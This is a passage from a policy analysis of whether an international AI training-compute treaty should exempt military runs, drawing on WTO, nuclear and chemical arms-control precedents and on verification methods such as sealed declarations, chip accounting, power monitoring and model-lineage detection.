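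In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. They held that the emergency the United States relied on, a worldwide excess of steel and aluminum capacity, was not comparable in gravity to a war. Another panel rejected an American security defense of labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The US Trade Representative's office replied that the WTO had no authority to review national security decisions and that the tariffs would stay. The following month the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments. Under WTO rules, the panels' reports could not take effect while the appeals were pending.

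The prediction about compliance was right, and it matters for AI because any training treaty would need the United States. The US government has said for years that no outside body may judge its security claims. China told the 2019 panel that members have wide discretion to define their security interests, but later challenged the American tariffs. Either government might accept review of the other's training runs but resist review of its own.

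Even if a state ignores a ruling, other governments can cite it as an authoritative finding, which makes it harder for the offender to hide behind military secrecy. But the treaty should not let a state suspend a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal.

### Judges, proof and silence

The choice of judge depends partly on speed. Ukraine requested talks with Russia in September 2016, and the WTO panel's report came out in April 2019, about 31 months later. The example developer needs 87 days, so a training treaty would need a much faster procedure and a rule for what happens while a case is pending.

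> Another party may challenge a military entry within 14 days of registration. A panel of three experts, none from the states in dispute, shall rule within the next 40 days. The run shall not pass the limit until the panel rules.

The last day to challenge the example entry would be 13 February, and the panel would have to rule by 25 March, four days before the run reached 10^27 FLOP. A genuine military program would not be delayed if the panel met its deadline. If the panel were late, the developer could pause the run.

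A vote by the treaty's members would be simpler, but governments might vote with their allies. If the United States and China were the only members, there would be no neutral votes, so the panel would have to come from third countries. Both governments would resist giving outsiders a say over military programs. They may prefer a panel that can apply only the three rules above and has no power to decide whether a weapon is wise or a threat is real.

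The state that claims the exemption should carry the burden of proof, because it controls the contracts, training plans and test results. An optional part of the OECD tax convention has a similar rule. A company that fails the ordinary conditions for treaty benefits must demonstrate to the tax authority that obtaining them was not a principal purpose of its establishment or operations. To keep rivals from challenging every military entry just to learn about secret programs, a challenger should first have to give specific grounds, such as the developer's announcement of a summer product launch or satellite images of a cluster far larger than the stated task seems to need. The burden would then move to the state that registered the run.

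That state might refuse to answer. Article XXI also lets members withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. Russia cited this provision when Ukraine complained that Russia's account of the emergency was vague. Russia described the emergency through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighboring country, the loss of control over a border and the arrival of refugees. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's trade reports. The panel accepted the answer because the conflict was public knowledge.

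No public event could show in the same way that an army needs a model trained with 3×10^27 FLOP. If a state stays silent, the panel will usually have no substitute for the state's explanation.

> A state may decline to answer any question. The panel shall then decide on the evidence it has, and shall not exempt the run on the basis of a military status that the state has not proved.

Under this draft, a ministry may lawfully refuse to say what its models are for, but if it refuses, it gets no exemption from the training limit. A ministry with a secret program could therefore still train models up to the limit. If it refused to answer and then went past the limit, it would be in open breach. The general law of treaties lets the other parties respond to a serious breach by suspending all or part of the agreement, but governments that signed because they feared over-limit models would be reluctant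 to free everyone to build them.

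## Rules that limit what the exemption is worth

A state can defeat any test of a training run's purpose by hiding the commercial plans behind it. Drafters can prepare for that by limiting what a developer gains from a false military label. They could hold military runs to the same limit as civilian ones, cap exempt work and confine it to one site, keep counting it, or bar the finished model from civilian use. Nuclear and chemical arms control offer precedents for these rules. The draft clauses below are illustrations.

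### The same limit for both

The training limit applies to every run in a state's territory or under its control. Registering a run as military may restrict what inspectors see, but it does not let the run use more computation.

Under this clause, the example run breaks the treaty on its 29th day even if it is registered as military. A ministry might still register a run as military to keep its data secret, but the developer could not use any more computation as a result.

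The United States and the Soviet Union adopted a similar rule to close a gap in one of their treaties. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped weapon tests at 150 kilotons but did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as engineering projects. The exemption was for civilian rather than military work, and either government could have used it by labeling a large weapon test a peaceful explosion. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, explains that nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear explosives use essentially the same technology. The American government did not seek ratification of the 1974 treaty until the two countries had agreed on a companion treaty for peaceful explosions.

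That companion, the *PNE Treaty* (1976), set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE). The two treaties counted any explosion at a declared weapon test site as a weapon test and applied the rules for peaceful explosions everywhere else. Because the limits matched, a government could not set off a bigger explosion by moving it to the other kind of site.

A government might have used a peaceful explosion to develop a new device away from its test sites, so an agreed statement said that developmental testing was not a peaceful application, according to the U.S. State Department's *PNE Treaty*. The treaty also let a group of explosions total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could confirm that each one stayed within 150 kilotons. Unlike separate explosions, several training runs can be chained into one model, so a training treaty should not copy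 that allowance.

Two other provisions would also work well in an AI treaty. The protocol signed in 1976 let a government give as little as 30 days' notice of an explosion in an emergency, instead of up to 180, but lowered the cap for such explosions to 100 kilotons. An AI treaty could likewise let a ministry start an urgent run without the usual notice, provided the run stayed well below the limit. The PNE Treaty also barred either side from terminating it while the 1974 treaty remained in force, since that would have reopened the gap. If negotiators put military training runs in a separate agreement, they would need the same restriction on terminating it.

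The two governments had already dealt with this problem more bluntly in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, quotes Acting Secretary of State Ball, who explained to President Kennedy that peaceful explosions were included because they were hard to tell apart from weapon tests without additional controls.

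Washington gave up little by accepting equal limits. The White House paper says the United States had not experimented with peaceful explosions for several years and had no plans to, although the Soviet Union still had a program. Equal limits on AI training would instead end special treatment for military runs, which both leading AI powers value. Even the nuclear treaties took a long time to become binding, and neither entered into force until December 1990.

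Negotiators might also set an equal limit as high as armed forces demand. If defense ministries insisted on 3×10^27 FLOP and negotiators agreed, every civilian developer could lawfully carry out the example run. A treaty meant to prevent uncontrollable models might do better with a lower civilian limit and a few exempt runs.

### A small allowance at one site

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons but lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and sulfur mustard, which it lists in Schedule 1. States may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, such as testing gas masks and antidotes. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

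The convention confines most production to a single small-scale facility, which the state must declare and open to inspectors and their monitoring instruments. It also allows some other approved sites to make up to 10 kilograms a year each, and laboratories to make smaller amounts. No reaction vessel at the main facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined capacity of all vessels above five litres may not exceed 500 litres. A state would have difficulty breaking the one-tonne rule with the equipment it was allowed to have.

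A training treaty could restrict chips in the same way:

> A state may conduct exempt runs at only one facility, which it shall declare and open to inspection. The facility shall hold no more than 160,000 H100-equivalents and shall not train jointly with chips elsewhere. Exempt runs shall use no more than 2×10^27 FLOP a year in total. The training of any one exempt model shall also use no more than 2×10^27 FLOP, counting all earlier stages.

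At the working speed assumed for the example run, 160,000 chips can perform about 2×10^27 FLOP in a year, so the hardware limits annual compute to roughly the same amount as the text does. The example run would take about 18 months on these chips, and the per-model limit would forbid it anyway. Without that limit, the developer could spread the run over two calendar years and stay within the annual allowance in both.

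The allowance would still let a developer train a model with twice the computation of any lawful civilian one. But each state could have only one such model a year, so it could not use the allowance to shelter its whole AI industry. Developers that failed to get the allowance would also have a reason to report a competitor that misused it.

Some AI treaty proposals already limit what an exempt operator may train, although their operator is international. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Bilge in which only a joint laboratory may train above 10^23 FLOP and nobody may exceed 2.5×10^25, so the laboratory's limit is 250 times everyone else's. A proposal by Cass-Beggs and others also has an upper threshold, but defines it as "unacceptable risk" instead of an amount of computation, and would lift the ban once adequate controls existed.

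The comparison with chemical weapons fails in two ways. Protective research needs little sarin, so a low cap barely restricts a defense ministry, but a ministry that wants the best available model has no similar limit on what it needs. A quantity of a chemical also has to be divided among its users, who eventually consume it, whereas anyone who holds a model's parameters can copy them to serve any number of users at once. A cap on production therefore has to come with a rule on who may use the model.

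The number of exempt runs would also grow with membership. If 20 states each used their full allowance, they would train 20 over-limit models a year, and a government with no military need might train one because the treaty allowed it. Negotiators could avoid this by setting one worldwide allowance, but they would then have to agree on who received it.

They could also copy the convention's list of purposes, which excludes most military work. Its protective exemption lets armies study the banned chemicals to defend against them. The equivalent for AI would exempt only runs used to test defenses against over-limit models, so the example developer's general-purpose model would not qualify. But a judge would then have to examine the purpose of each run, which a simple cap avoids.

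### Counting what the treaty exempts

States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for those safeguards agreements. Paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military activity that the treaty does not prohibit, in practice mainly submarine reactors.

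The state must first inform the IAEA of the military activity. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while the material is exempt, and that the military use does not break an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

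Paragraph 14 also protects military secrets. The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

A training treaty could exempt runs on similar terms:

> A state shall report the amount of computation used in each exempt run, the size of the model and every organization that holds its parameters. The state need not describe the military task. Exempt computation counts towards the state's annual allowance of 5×10^27 FLOP for all runs above 10^26 FLOP.

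The first two sentences follow paragraph 14. Reporting alone would reduce the developer's gain only a little, but it would create a record of the model and make a later civilian copy easier to recognize as a breach.

The last sentence goes further, because it makes an exempt run reduce the number of civilian runs the state can allow. An allowance of 5×10^27 FLOP is enough for five civilian runs at the limit. The example run would use 60% of it, leaving enough for only two. The government would have to choose between one relabelled project and three lawful ones, and the other domestic developers would probably object. A ministry with a genuine military need could still go ahead, but it would have to persuade the rest of its government that the model was worth giving up three civilian runs.

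Countries that export advanced chips could also limit the exemption by making buyers promise to use the chips only for civilian work. A rule modeled on paragraph 14 would then bar the buyer's government from using those chips in an exempt run, whatever its contract with the developer said.

### Submarines under paragraph 14

Australia, Brazil and South Korea are trying to use such an exemption for nuclear-powered submarines that would carry no nuclear weapons. The length of their negotiations shows how hard it can be to agree on the reporting rules.

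Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, Britain and the United States are helping Australia replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a joint statement published by Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna, said in June 2026 that Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating an arrangement under Article 14 of Australia's own agreement, which is equivalent to paragraph 14. They had not yet settled, for example, the areas in which inspectors would measure material entering and leaving. The three governments promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm that nobody has diverted any declared material. Outsiders can't judge whether they have kept that promise until the arrangement is finished.

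Under the AUKUS partners' cooperation agreement, the United States and Britain may not transfer any nuclear material for the submarines until Australia has its Article 14 arrangement, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission. A training treaty could similarly bar an exempt run from starting until the state and the treaty body agree on how to count it.

Governments also disagree about who should approve the terms. The AUKUS partners say that any state may negotiate directly and confidentially with the IAEA, and that its director general will then send the finished arrangement to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors for "appropriate action". The phrase leaves unclear whether the board could reject the arrangement. China has repeatedly put the subject on the board's agenda. A British foreign ministry statement, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September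 2026* (FCDO, 2026), called China's agenda item politically motivated and said suggestions that anyone would bypass the board were "categorically false".

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, also objected in September, saying that AUKUS did not fully fit the IAEA's standards, according to Sputnik's *AUKUS Poses Nuclear Proliferation Threat* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its report does not identify a rule that the partners have broken.

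The dispute has since spread to South Korea. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that the country formally notified the IAEA in September that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14. On 18 November, China's ambassador said that the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel. The US State Department replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. South Korea plans to make the fuel itself from imported low-enriched uranium, so its negotiators will also have to settle which stages of fuel production count as military. Negotiators of a training treaty would face the same question about data preparation and test runs.

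Brazil's case comes under a separate safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency. Article 13 of that agreement, which Brazil quotes in a paper for an NPT review conference, provides special procedures for material used in "nuclear propulsion or in the operation of any vehicle, including submarines and prototypes". This is narrower than paragraph 14 because it names the exempt activity. A training treaty could likewise name the military tasks that qualify instead of exempting defense work in general.

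Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it had decided to start talks on the procedures, according to the IAEA's *Rapport du Directeur général* (2024). *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna) describes the cooperation on them as ongoing. Brazil argues that its record is impeccable and its submarine poses no proliferation risk. But Stewart (2022) noted that Brazil had not accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. He expected others to see that gap as incompatible with military nuclear fuel work, and Brazil to explore accepting a protocol as part of the talks. An AI treaty could make the same bargain explicit by allowing exempt runs only in states that accept closer inspection of their civilian runs.

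The AUKUS talks have lasted years, while the example run takes 87 days, so the parties to a training treaty could not negotiate reporting terms separately for each run. The treaty would have to include standard terms that a state must accept before starting its run.

### When an exempt model returns to civilian use

An agency can reapply safeguards to nuclear fuel when it comes back from a submarine, because the fuel can only be in one place at a time. A model, however, can run on a military network and in a consumer app simultaneously.

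Bringing a returning model back under the treaty's ordinary rules also works only if the model could have been lawful. A military model trained with 8×10^26 FLOP could become a civilian product once its developer met the civilian safety requirements. The example model could not, so the EU AI Act's rule on later civilian use needs a stricter counterpart:

> If an exempt model exceeds the civilian limit, nobody shall sell, release or use it for any purpose other than the military one in its declaration. This rule covers every copy of the model, every model made by training it further or trained mainly on its outputs, and use in the developer's own research. If the state or the developer breaks the rule, the training run counts as civilian from its first step.

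The last sentence would need an exception to the rule that freezes a run's status before training, so that a run could later lose its military status but never gain it. The state would have exceeded the limit by 2×10^27 FLOP, and the treaty could require it to give up two civilian runs at the limit to make up for the excess. Similarly, a country that exceeds its European Union fishing quota can lose part of a later one.

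The American negotiators of the PNE Treaty had a principle that would help interpret such a clause. According to the White House paper, their first objective was to keep peaceful explosions from providing weapons benefits that the 1974 treaty otherwise ruled out. An AI treaty could reverse this and say that exempt runs must not provide civilian benefits that the training limit otherwise rules out.

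The words about outputs are meant to prevent distillation, which would take little computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need about 2×10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, less than 0.1% of the computation in the example run. Even if writing used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as training, the developer's million chips would finish in about 14 hours.

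A developer could easily get around the word "mainly" by mixing the exempt model's outputs with other data until the outputs made up only 40% of the total. A lower threshold, such as 1%, would catch more cases but could also catch a developer that had unknowingly collected the same text from the internet. A ban on moving any training data out of the exempt facility would be easier to apply, since inspectors would not have to calculate shares.

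Internal research is harder to control, because engineers can remember what they learned from the exempt model. The treaty could require separate staff for exempt and civilian work, with a year's wait before anyone moved from one to the other. That would be expensive for a small developer, and staff would still talk to former colleagues.

The rule could work without blocking all of the model's civilian value. With the starting numbers used earlier, relabelling became unprofitable once the developer could keep less than about 18% of that value, so a rule that let the developer keep 10% would still be enough.

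The bar might not have to be permanent, either. The example model uses three times the permitted computation. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate mentioned earlier, lawful developers could match the model about a year after its training ends, so a one-year bar would cover most of its commercial advantage. A model with ten times the permitted computation would stay ahead for about two years. But a time limit would suit a treaty about fair competition better than one about dangerous models, because an uncontrollable model would still be unsafe a year later.

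A strict bar on civilian use would also have drawbacks. If a military model found a serious flaw in hospital software, the clause, read literally, would stop the ministry from warning the software's maker, because the warning would be a civilian use of the model's work. Negotiators could let armed forces publish facts needed to prevent harm, while still forbidding them to release the model or a large collection of its outputs. The bar would also prevent the kind of spread to civilian use that Belfield sees as a benefit of defense projects such as GPS.

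A bar on civilian use is most likely to fail for political reasons. A government that has paid for a $4.2 billion model will face pressure to let hospitals, schools and companies use it, particularly if a rival country has a better civilian model. It also controls the military declaration and could describe almost any public service as part of national defense. The bar's effectiveness therefore depends on how well other states can detect when the model is being used for non-military purposes.

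### Whether to have an exemption at all

Some people who want training limits, including Scher and colleagues, would not exempt armed forces, because a model trained over the limit may escape human control whoever trains it. A secure military building may keep thieves from stealing the model, but it does not solve the problem of controlling it.

An exemption also undermines the reason for the limit. If training beyond the limit is too dangerous, no ministry can safely do it. If the limit is set well below the dangerous level, every government will have a hospital or research project that seems to deserve an exemption as much as its army does. A rule with no exceptions is easier to defend because no government has to explain why another government's favorite project is safe.

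Supporters of an exemption reply that the major military powers will not sign a treaty that limits their armed forces, so the alternative to an imperfect treaty is no treaty. The NPT gives them a strong precedent because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons and left room for other members to use nuclear material in submarines. In its September statement, the FCDO said that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion and that Australia's plans were consistent with the treaty's letter and spirit. Three governments that strongly support nuclear inspections are defending a military exemption more than half a century after the drafters allowed for it.

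Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and Hegseth's demand for models for "any lawful use" suggest that the United States would resist such rules, but this evidence is indirect because neither man was talking about a treaty exemption. China's objections to the submarine arrangements show that Beijing wants more control over exemptions that help its rivals, not that it would give up one for its own armed forces.

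Great powers have sometimes accepted limits on their own armed forces. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty applied directly to American and Soviet weapons programs, and according to the White House paper, both countries had carried out many tests above its 150-kiloton limit in the previous decade. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon and makes no exception for the strongest states. But these treaties were easier to accept than a training limit might be. The test ban still allowed substantial nuclear tests, and by the 1990s the major powers had little use for chemical weapons. A defense ministry that expects AI to determine who wins the next war would give up much more by accepting a limit on training.

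Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty must accommodate American and Chinese interests. They would give both countries control of the treaty's executive council and support their independent efforts to check each other's compliance, but would let neither train above the limit. They admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

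The choice depends partly on how dangerous one thinks a single over-limit run would be. Suppose there would be ten such runs without a treaty, two under a treaty with a tight exemption, and none under a treaty with no exemption. Assume each run has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. The last column gives the point at which the two treaties carry the same overall risk.

| Chance of catastrophe per run | Risk from two exempt runs | Risk from ten runs without a treaty | How likely the treaty without an exemption must be, as a share of the other treaty's chance |
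|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 79% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 25% |

If the treaty with an exemption has a 50% chance of adoption, someone who puts the danger at 1% per run should prefer the stricter treaty only if its chance of adoption is above about 40%. Someone who puts the danger at 50% should prefer the stricter treaty even if its chance is only about 13%. Two people could therefore agree about what governments are likely to sign and still want different treaties.

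Relabelling weakens the case for an exemption even for people who think each run is fairly safe. If a loosely worded clause let eight runs go ahead instead of two, the 79% in the first row would fall to about 19%. There would be little reason to give up a stricter treaty for one that stopped only two runs in ten.

These numbers are based on the assumption that a military run is as dangerous as a civilian one. The danger might be lower if a defense ministry kept its model off public networks, or higher if it connected the model to weapons. The numbers also don't account for the possibility that governments sign a weak treaty first and tighten it later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1974 and 1976.

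For a treaty meant mainly to prevent uncontrollable AI, the case against a military exemption is stronger than the case for one, which rests on a prediction about what governments will sign. The historical record on that is mixed. Negotiators could test the prediction before conceding anything by offering armed forces secrecy under the same limit and asking each ministry what it would still be unable to do. A ministry that mainly wanted to protect its data and targets might accept. One that refused would have to say how much more computation it wanted, and negotiators could then bargain over that amount instead of an open-ended right.

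## Checking a declared status without opening military work

Governments can cap exempt runs, freeze their status or bar their models from civilian use, but other states must be able to detect cheating. An inspector needs to know when the state declared the run's status, how much computation the run used, where the chips were, and whether any civilian model came from the exempt one. In principle, the inspector can learn all of this without seeing what the military model does. A rule requiring the state to prove a military need is harder to apply while keeping the work secret, because someone has to read the explanation.

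### When the state declared the run

A public register can show the date of an entry, but a ministry may not want rivals to see the contract or the lists of users and sites behind it. A sealed declaration lets the state commit to the text of those documents on a certain date without handing them over.

The seal is the output of a hash function, a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly recover the document from its fingerprint or write a second document that matches it.

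Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a system for North Korea, which might have to declare its nuclear sites in a disarmament deal but would fear giving the United States a list of targets. For the example run, it could work like this:

1. On 28 January 2030, the treaty body sends the state a new random number.
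2. The state divides its declaration into 16 items, such as the contract, the users and the sources of money. To each item it adds the treaty body's number and a secret random number of its own, and it computes a fingerprint for each.
3. It joins the 16 fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one is left.
4. On 30 January, it deposits that last fingerprint, typically 64 characters long, in the register.
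5. On 10 February, a rival challenges the claim that a contract existed. The state hands over the contract item with its random numbers, plus four of the other fingerprints. The inspector recomputes the last fingerprint and compares it with the deposited one.

If the two match, the state had written that text by 30 January. The other 15 items stay sealed. Without the secret random numbers, a rival could compute the fingerprints of "armed forces only" and "armed forces and the public" and see which one the state had used. The treaty body's number stops the state from reusing an old seal for a new run.

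Hash functions can become insecure with age. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint using SHA-1, an older hash function. A state that could do this might create one seal that matches both a civilian and a military contract, then reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two functions, one chosen by each side, so that the seal holds as long as either function is sound. A state could also cheat more simply by depositing two seals for one run. The treaty should therefore number the runs, accept one seal for each, and leave the status, start date and maximum computation unsealed for everyone to read.

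*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to records that change. Each new record about a warhead contains a commitment to the previous one, so a state cannot later rewrite the history. The system also produces a mathematical proof that each change obeys the treaty, without revealing the change. The software is open source, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

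A seal proves when a text existed, but the text may still be false. Perry and Zhukov expect Washington and Moscow to keep accurate warhead databases because a mistake could mean losing track of a weapon. A ministry has no comparable reason to keep an honest record of a developer's plans for a summer product launch.

The seal also does not show when training began. The developer could deposit fingerprints of the untrained parameters and of each checkpoint, and inspectors could compare the deposit dates with the site's power readings.

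### How much computation the run used

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that cloud companies would use to report each customer's computation:

Computation = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

At an exempt site, an inspector can count the chips, look up their peak speed and measure how long they run. Utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve (40% in the example run), is harder to check because the state could understate it.

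The inspector can avoid estimating how heavily the chips are used by assuming they always run at full speed. The earlier draft clause allowed one exempt site with 160,000 H100-equivalents and 2×10^27 FLOP a year. At full speed, those chips could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP a year. To enforce the allowance by counting chips alone, the treaty would have to limit the site to 64,000 H100-equivalents. That is stricter than necessary, since large runs do not get close to full speed. Drafters would also have to specify a number format, because many chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are less precise.

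The count is more useful as part of a national account, in which the state registers every advanced chip as either civilian or exempt. Inspectors check what the civilian chips computed. They count the exempt chips and use cameras to confirm that none leave, but nobody examines the software on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim of such accounting as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The example run needs about 2.1 billion chip-hours over 87 days. In that time, 160,000 exempt chips supply about 330 million, or 16% of the total. If the civilian chips are fully accounted for, the run would have required undeclared chips.

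Inspectors could also use a power meter outside the chips, since every operation uses energy, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that this check is weak when the operator wants to cheat. On an Nvidia A100 chip, changing the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two. An operator could do its declared work with little energy, let inspectors assume it needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

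They express the most that could be hidden as a share of the site's declared capacity:

Hidden share ≤ the smaller of (s × h + b) and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first expression is the energy limit, where s reflects the uncertainty about the energy used by declared work and b the uncertainty about idle power. The second is the time left on the chips, where γ is how much faster the hidden work runs in its own number format. Their measurements give an s of about 2.14, a b of about 0.26 and a γ of 2. The two limits meet when h is about 0.42. The hidden share is then 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out about 16% more hidden operations than the site could perform if it did only declared work.

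That figure is a worst case that a real operator may not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41 of capacity. With the most access they consider, including the right to re-run the declared work, the bound falls to 0.059. At full capacity, the example developer's million chips could perform 7.5×10^27 FLOP in 87 days. If they behaved like the A100, a share of 0.41 would hide 3.1×10^27 FLOP, enough for a second example run, while a share of 0.059 would hide about 4.4×10^26, below the limit. But a ministry is very unlikely to let foreigners re-run secret work, so the tighter bound is realistic only at civilian sites.

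Electrical measurements are better at distinguishing training from ordinary use. They could help check whether a military site only runs finished models and so needs no exemption from a training limit. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current while it was idle or answering requests. Software then flagged readings that looked different from those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

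At that rate, 160,000 chips would produce about 18,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time. An operator could also corrupt the baseline by secretly training while inspectors recorded it. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training, and no false alarms revealed the problem. The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters on a single chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

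### Where the chips were

At the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the example run's million H100s would draw about 1,000 megawatts and consume about 2.1 terawatt-hours over 87 days. The run would need slightly more power than Colossus 2, the largest operational AI data center known in September 2026, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists at about 946 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, but even if they halved the power, the run would draw about 500 megawatts, far above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

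Satellite images reveal these buildings mainly through their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and that large cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. They think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if the owner deliberately hides the site.

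How much that matters depends on the limit. At the example run's working speed per chip, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and even one with 100,000 would take more than nine months. The smaller site would take three days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

Ownership records narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The example run uses that many chips, but one owner would have to gather them all and find a gigawatt of power.

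A developer could instead spread the chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes such a gap in the institute's own draft treaty. The draft required registration only for clusters faster than 16 H100s, so a developer could train a model over the internet on thousands of unregistered clusters. The author simulated such networks and proposed also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. That rule would nearly double the cost of cheating and make the developer use five times as many sites. A million H100s in groups of 16 would need 62,500 sites, each with technicians who might reveal the project.

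Armed forces may also have smaller AI sites that they do not want to list. Philippe and colleagues' system can cover these with a sealed map. For North Korea, they use 151,200 grid points and seal a separate entry for each, including the empty ones. If a rival sees suspicious cooling equipment, it names the coordinates, and the state opens only that entry. Inspectors visit if the state had not declared the site, but an inspection can wait if it had.

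*Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies similar tools to missile silos. A state would open randomly selected silos so that satellite images could show they were empty. A ministry can't open the roof of a data center like this, so someone would have to go inside.

### Whether a civilian model came from an exempt one

Inspectors could begin by watching what leaves the exempt site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data center. The operator keeps the data and, if an inspector challenges a fingerprint, sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, an inspector who challenged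 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of catching it.

A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. If the site sends out two petabytes a year, that is 0.1% of its outgoing traffic. Nobody has built the device yet, and it would cover only the cables, so a person could still carry the model out on a pocket-sized drive.

If a copy got out, inspectors would have to recognize it. An exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original, but changing one parameter changes the fingerprint, so researchers look for similarities that survive further training. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) says there is still relatively little research on this, and that a pioneering method needs the data used to adapt the model, which a cheat would not hand over.

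*TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by how they represent words and gives each pair a similarity score. The average scores show how much the categories overlap:

| Relationship between the two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Trained on identical data | 0.349 |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version (three pairs) | 0.332 |
| Same family | 0.276 |
| Successive generations | 0.248 |
| Unrelated | 0.166 |

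Related models clearly score higher than unrelated ones, but models that share training data score slightly higher than a parent and its child. The example developer would probably use much of the same text for its exempt and civilian models, so two models trained separately could appear related. *TokenPrint* also examined five models made by training existing base models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. It ranked the true base first for only one of them, though in the top two for all five.

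Distillation is a harder case because the new model need not inherit any of the old model's parameters. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tests a method that examines parameters, using small models whose ancestry the researchers controlled. The paper counts distilled models as unrelated, so a developer that distilled the exempt model should pass such a test even if the test works perfectly. The language models it tested had about 30 million parameters, some 30,000 times fewer than a trillion-parameter model.

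Other researchers look for distillation directly:

- *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student model's parameters but not the teacher's. A ministry could therefore keep the exempt model's parameters to itself.
- *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing methods could not reliably identify the data used for distillation. Its own method does better, but is weaker on pre-training data, where a developer could mix in the exempt model's outputs.
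- *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes work on watermarks, which are detectable patterns that the teacher's owner puts into its outputs. A ministry might refuse to use them, because they could also reveal which messages its model had written.

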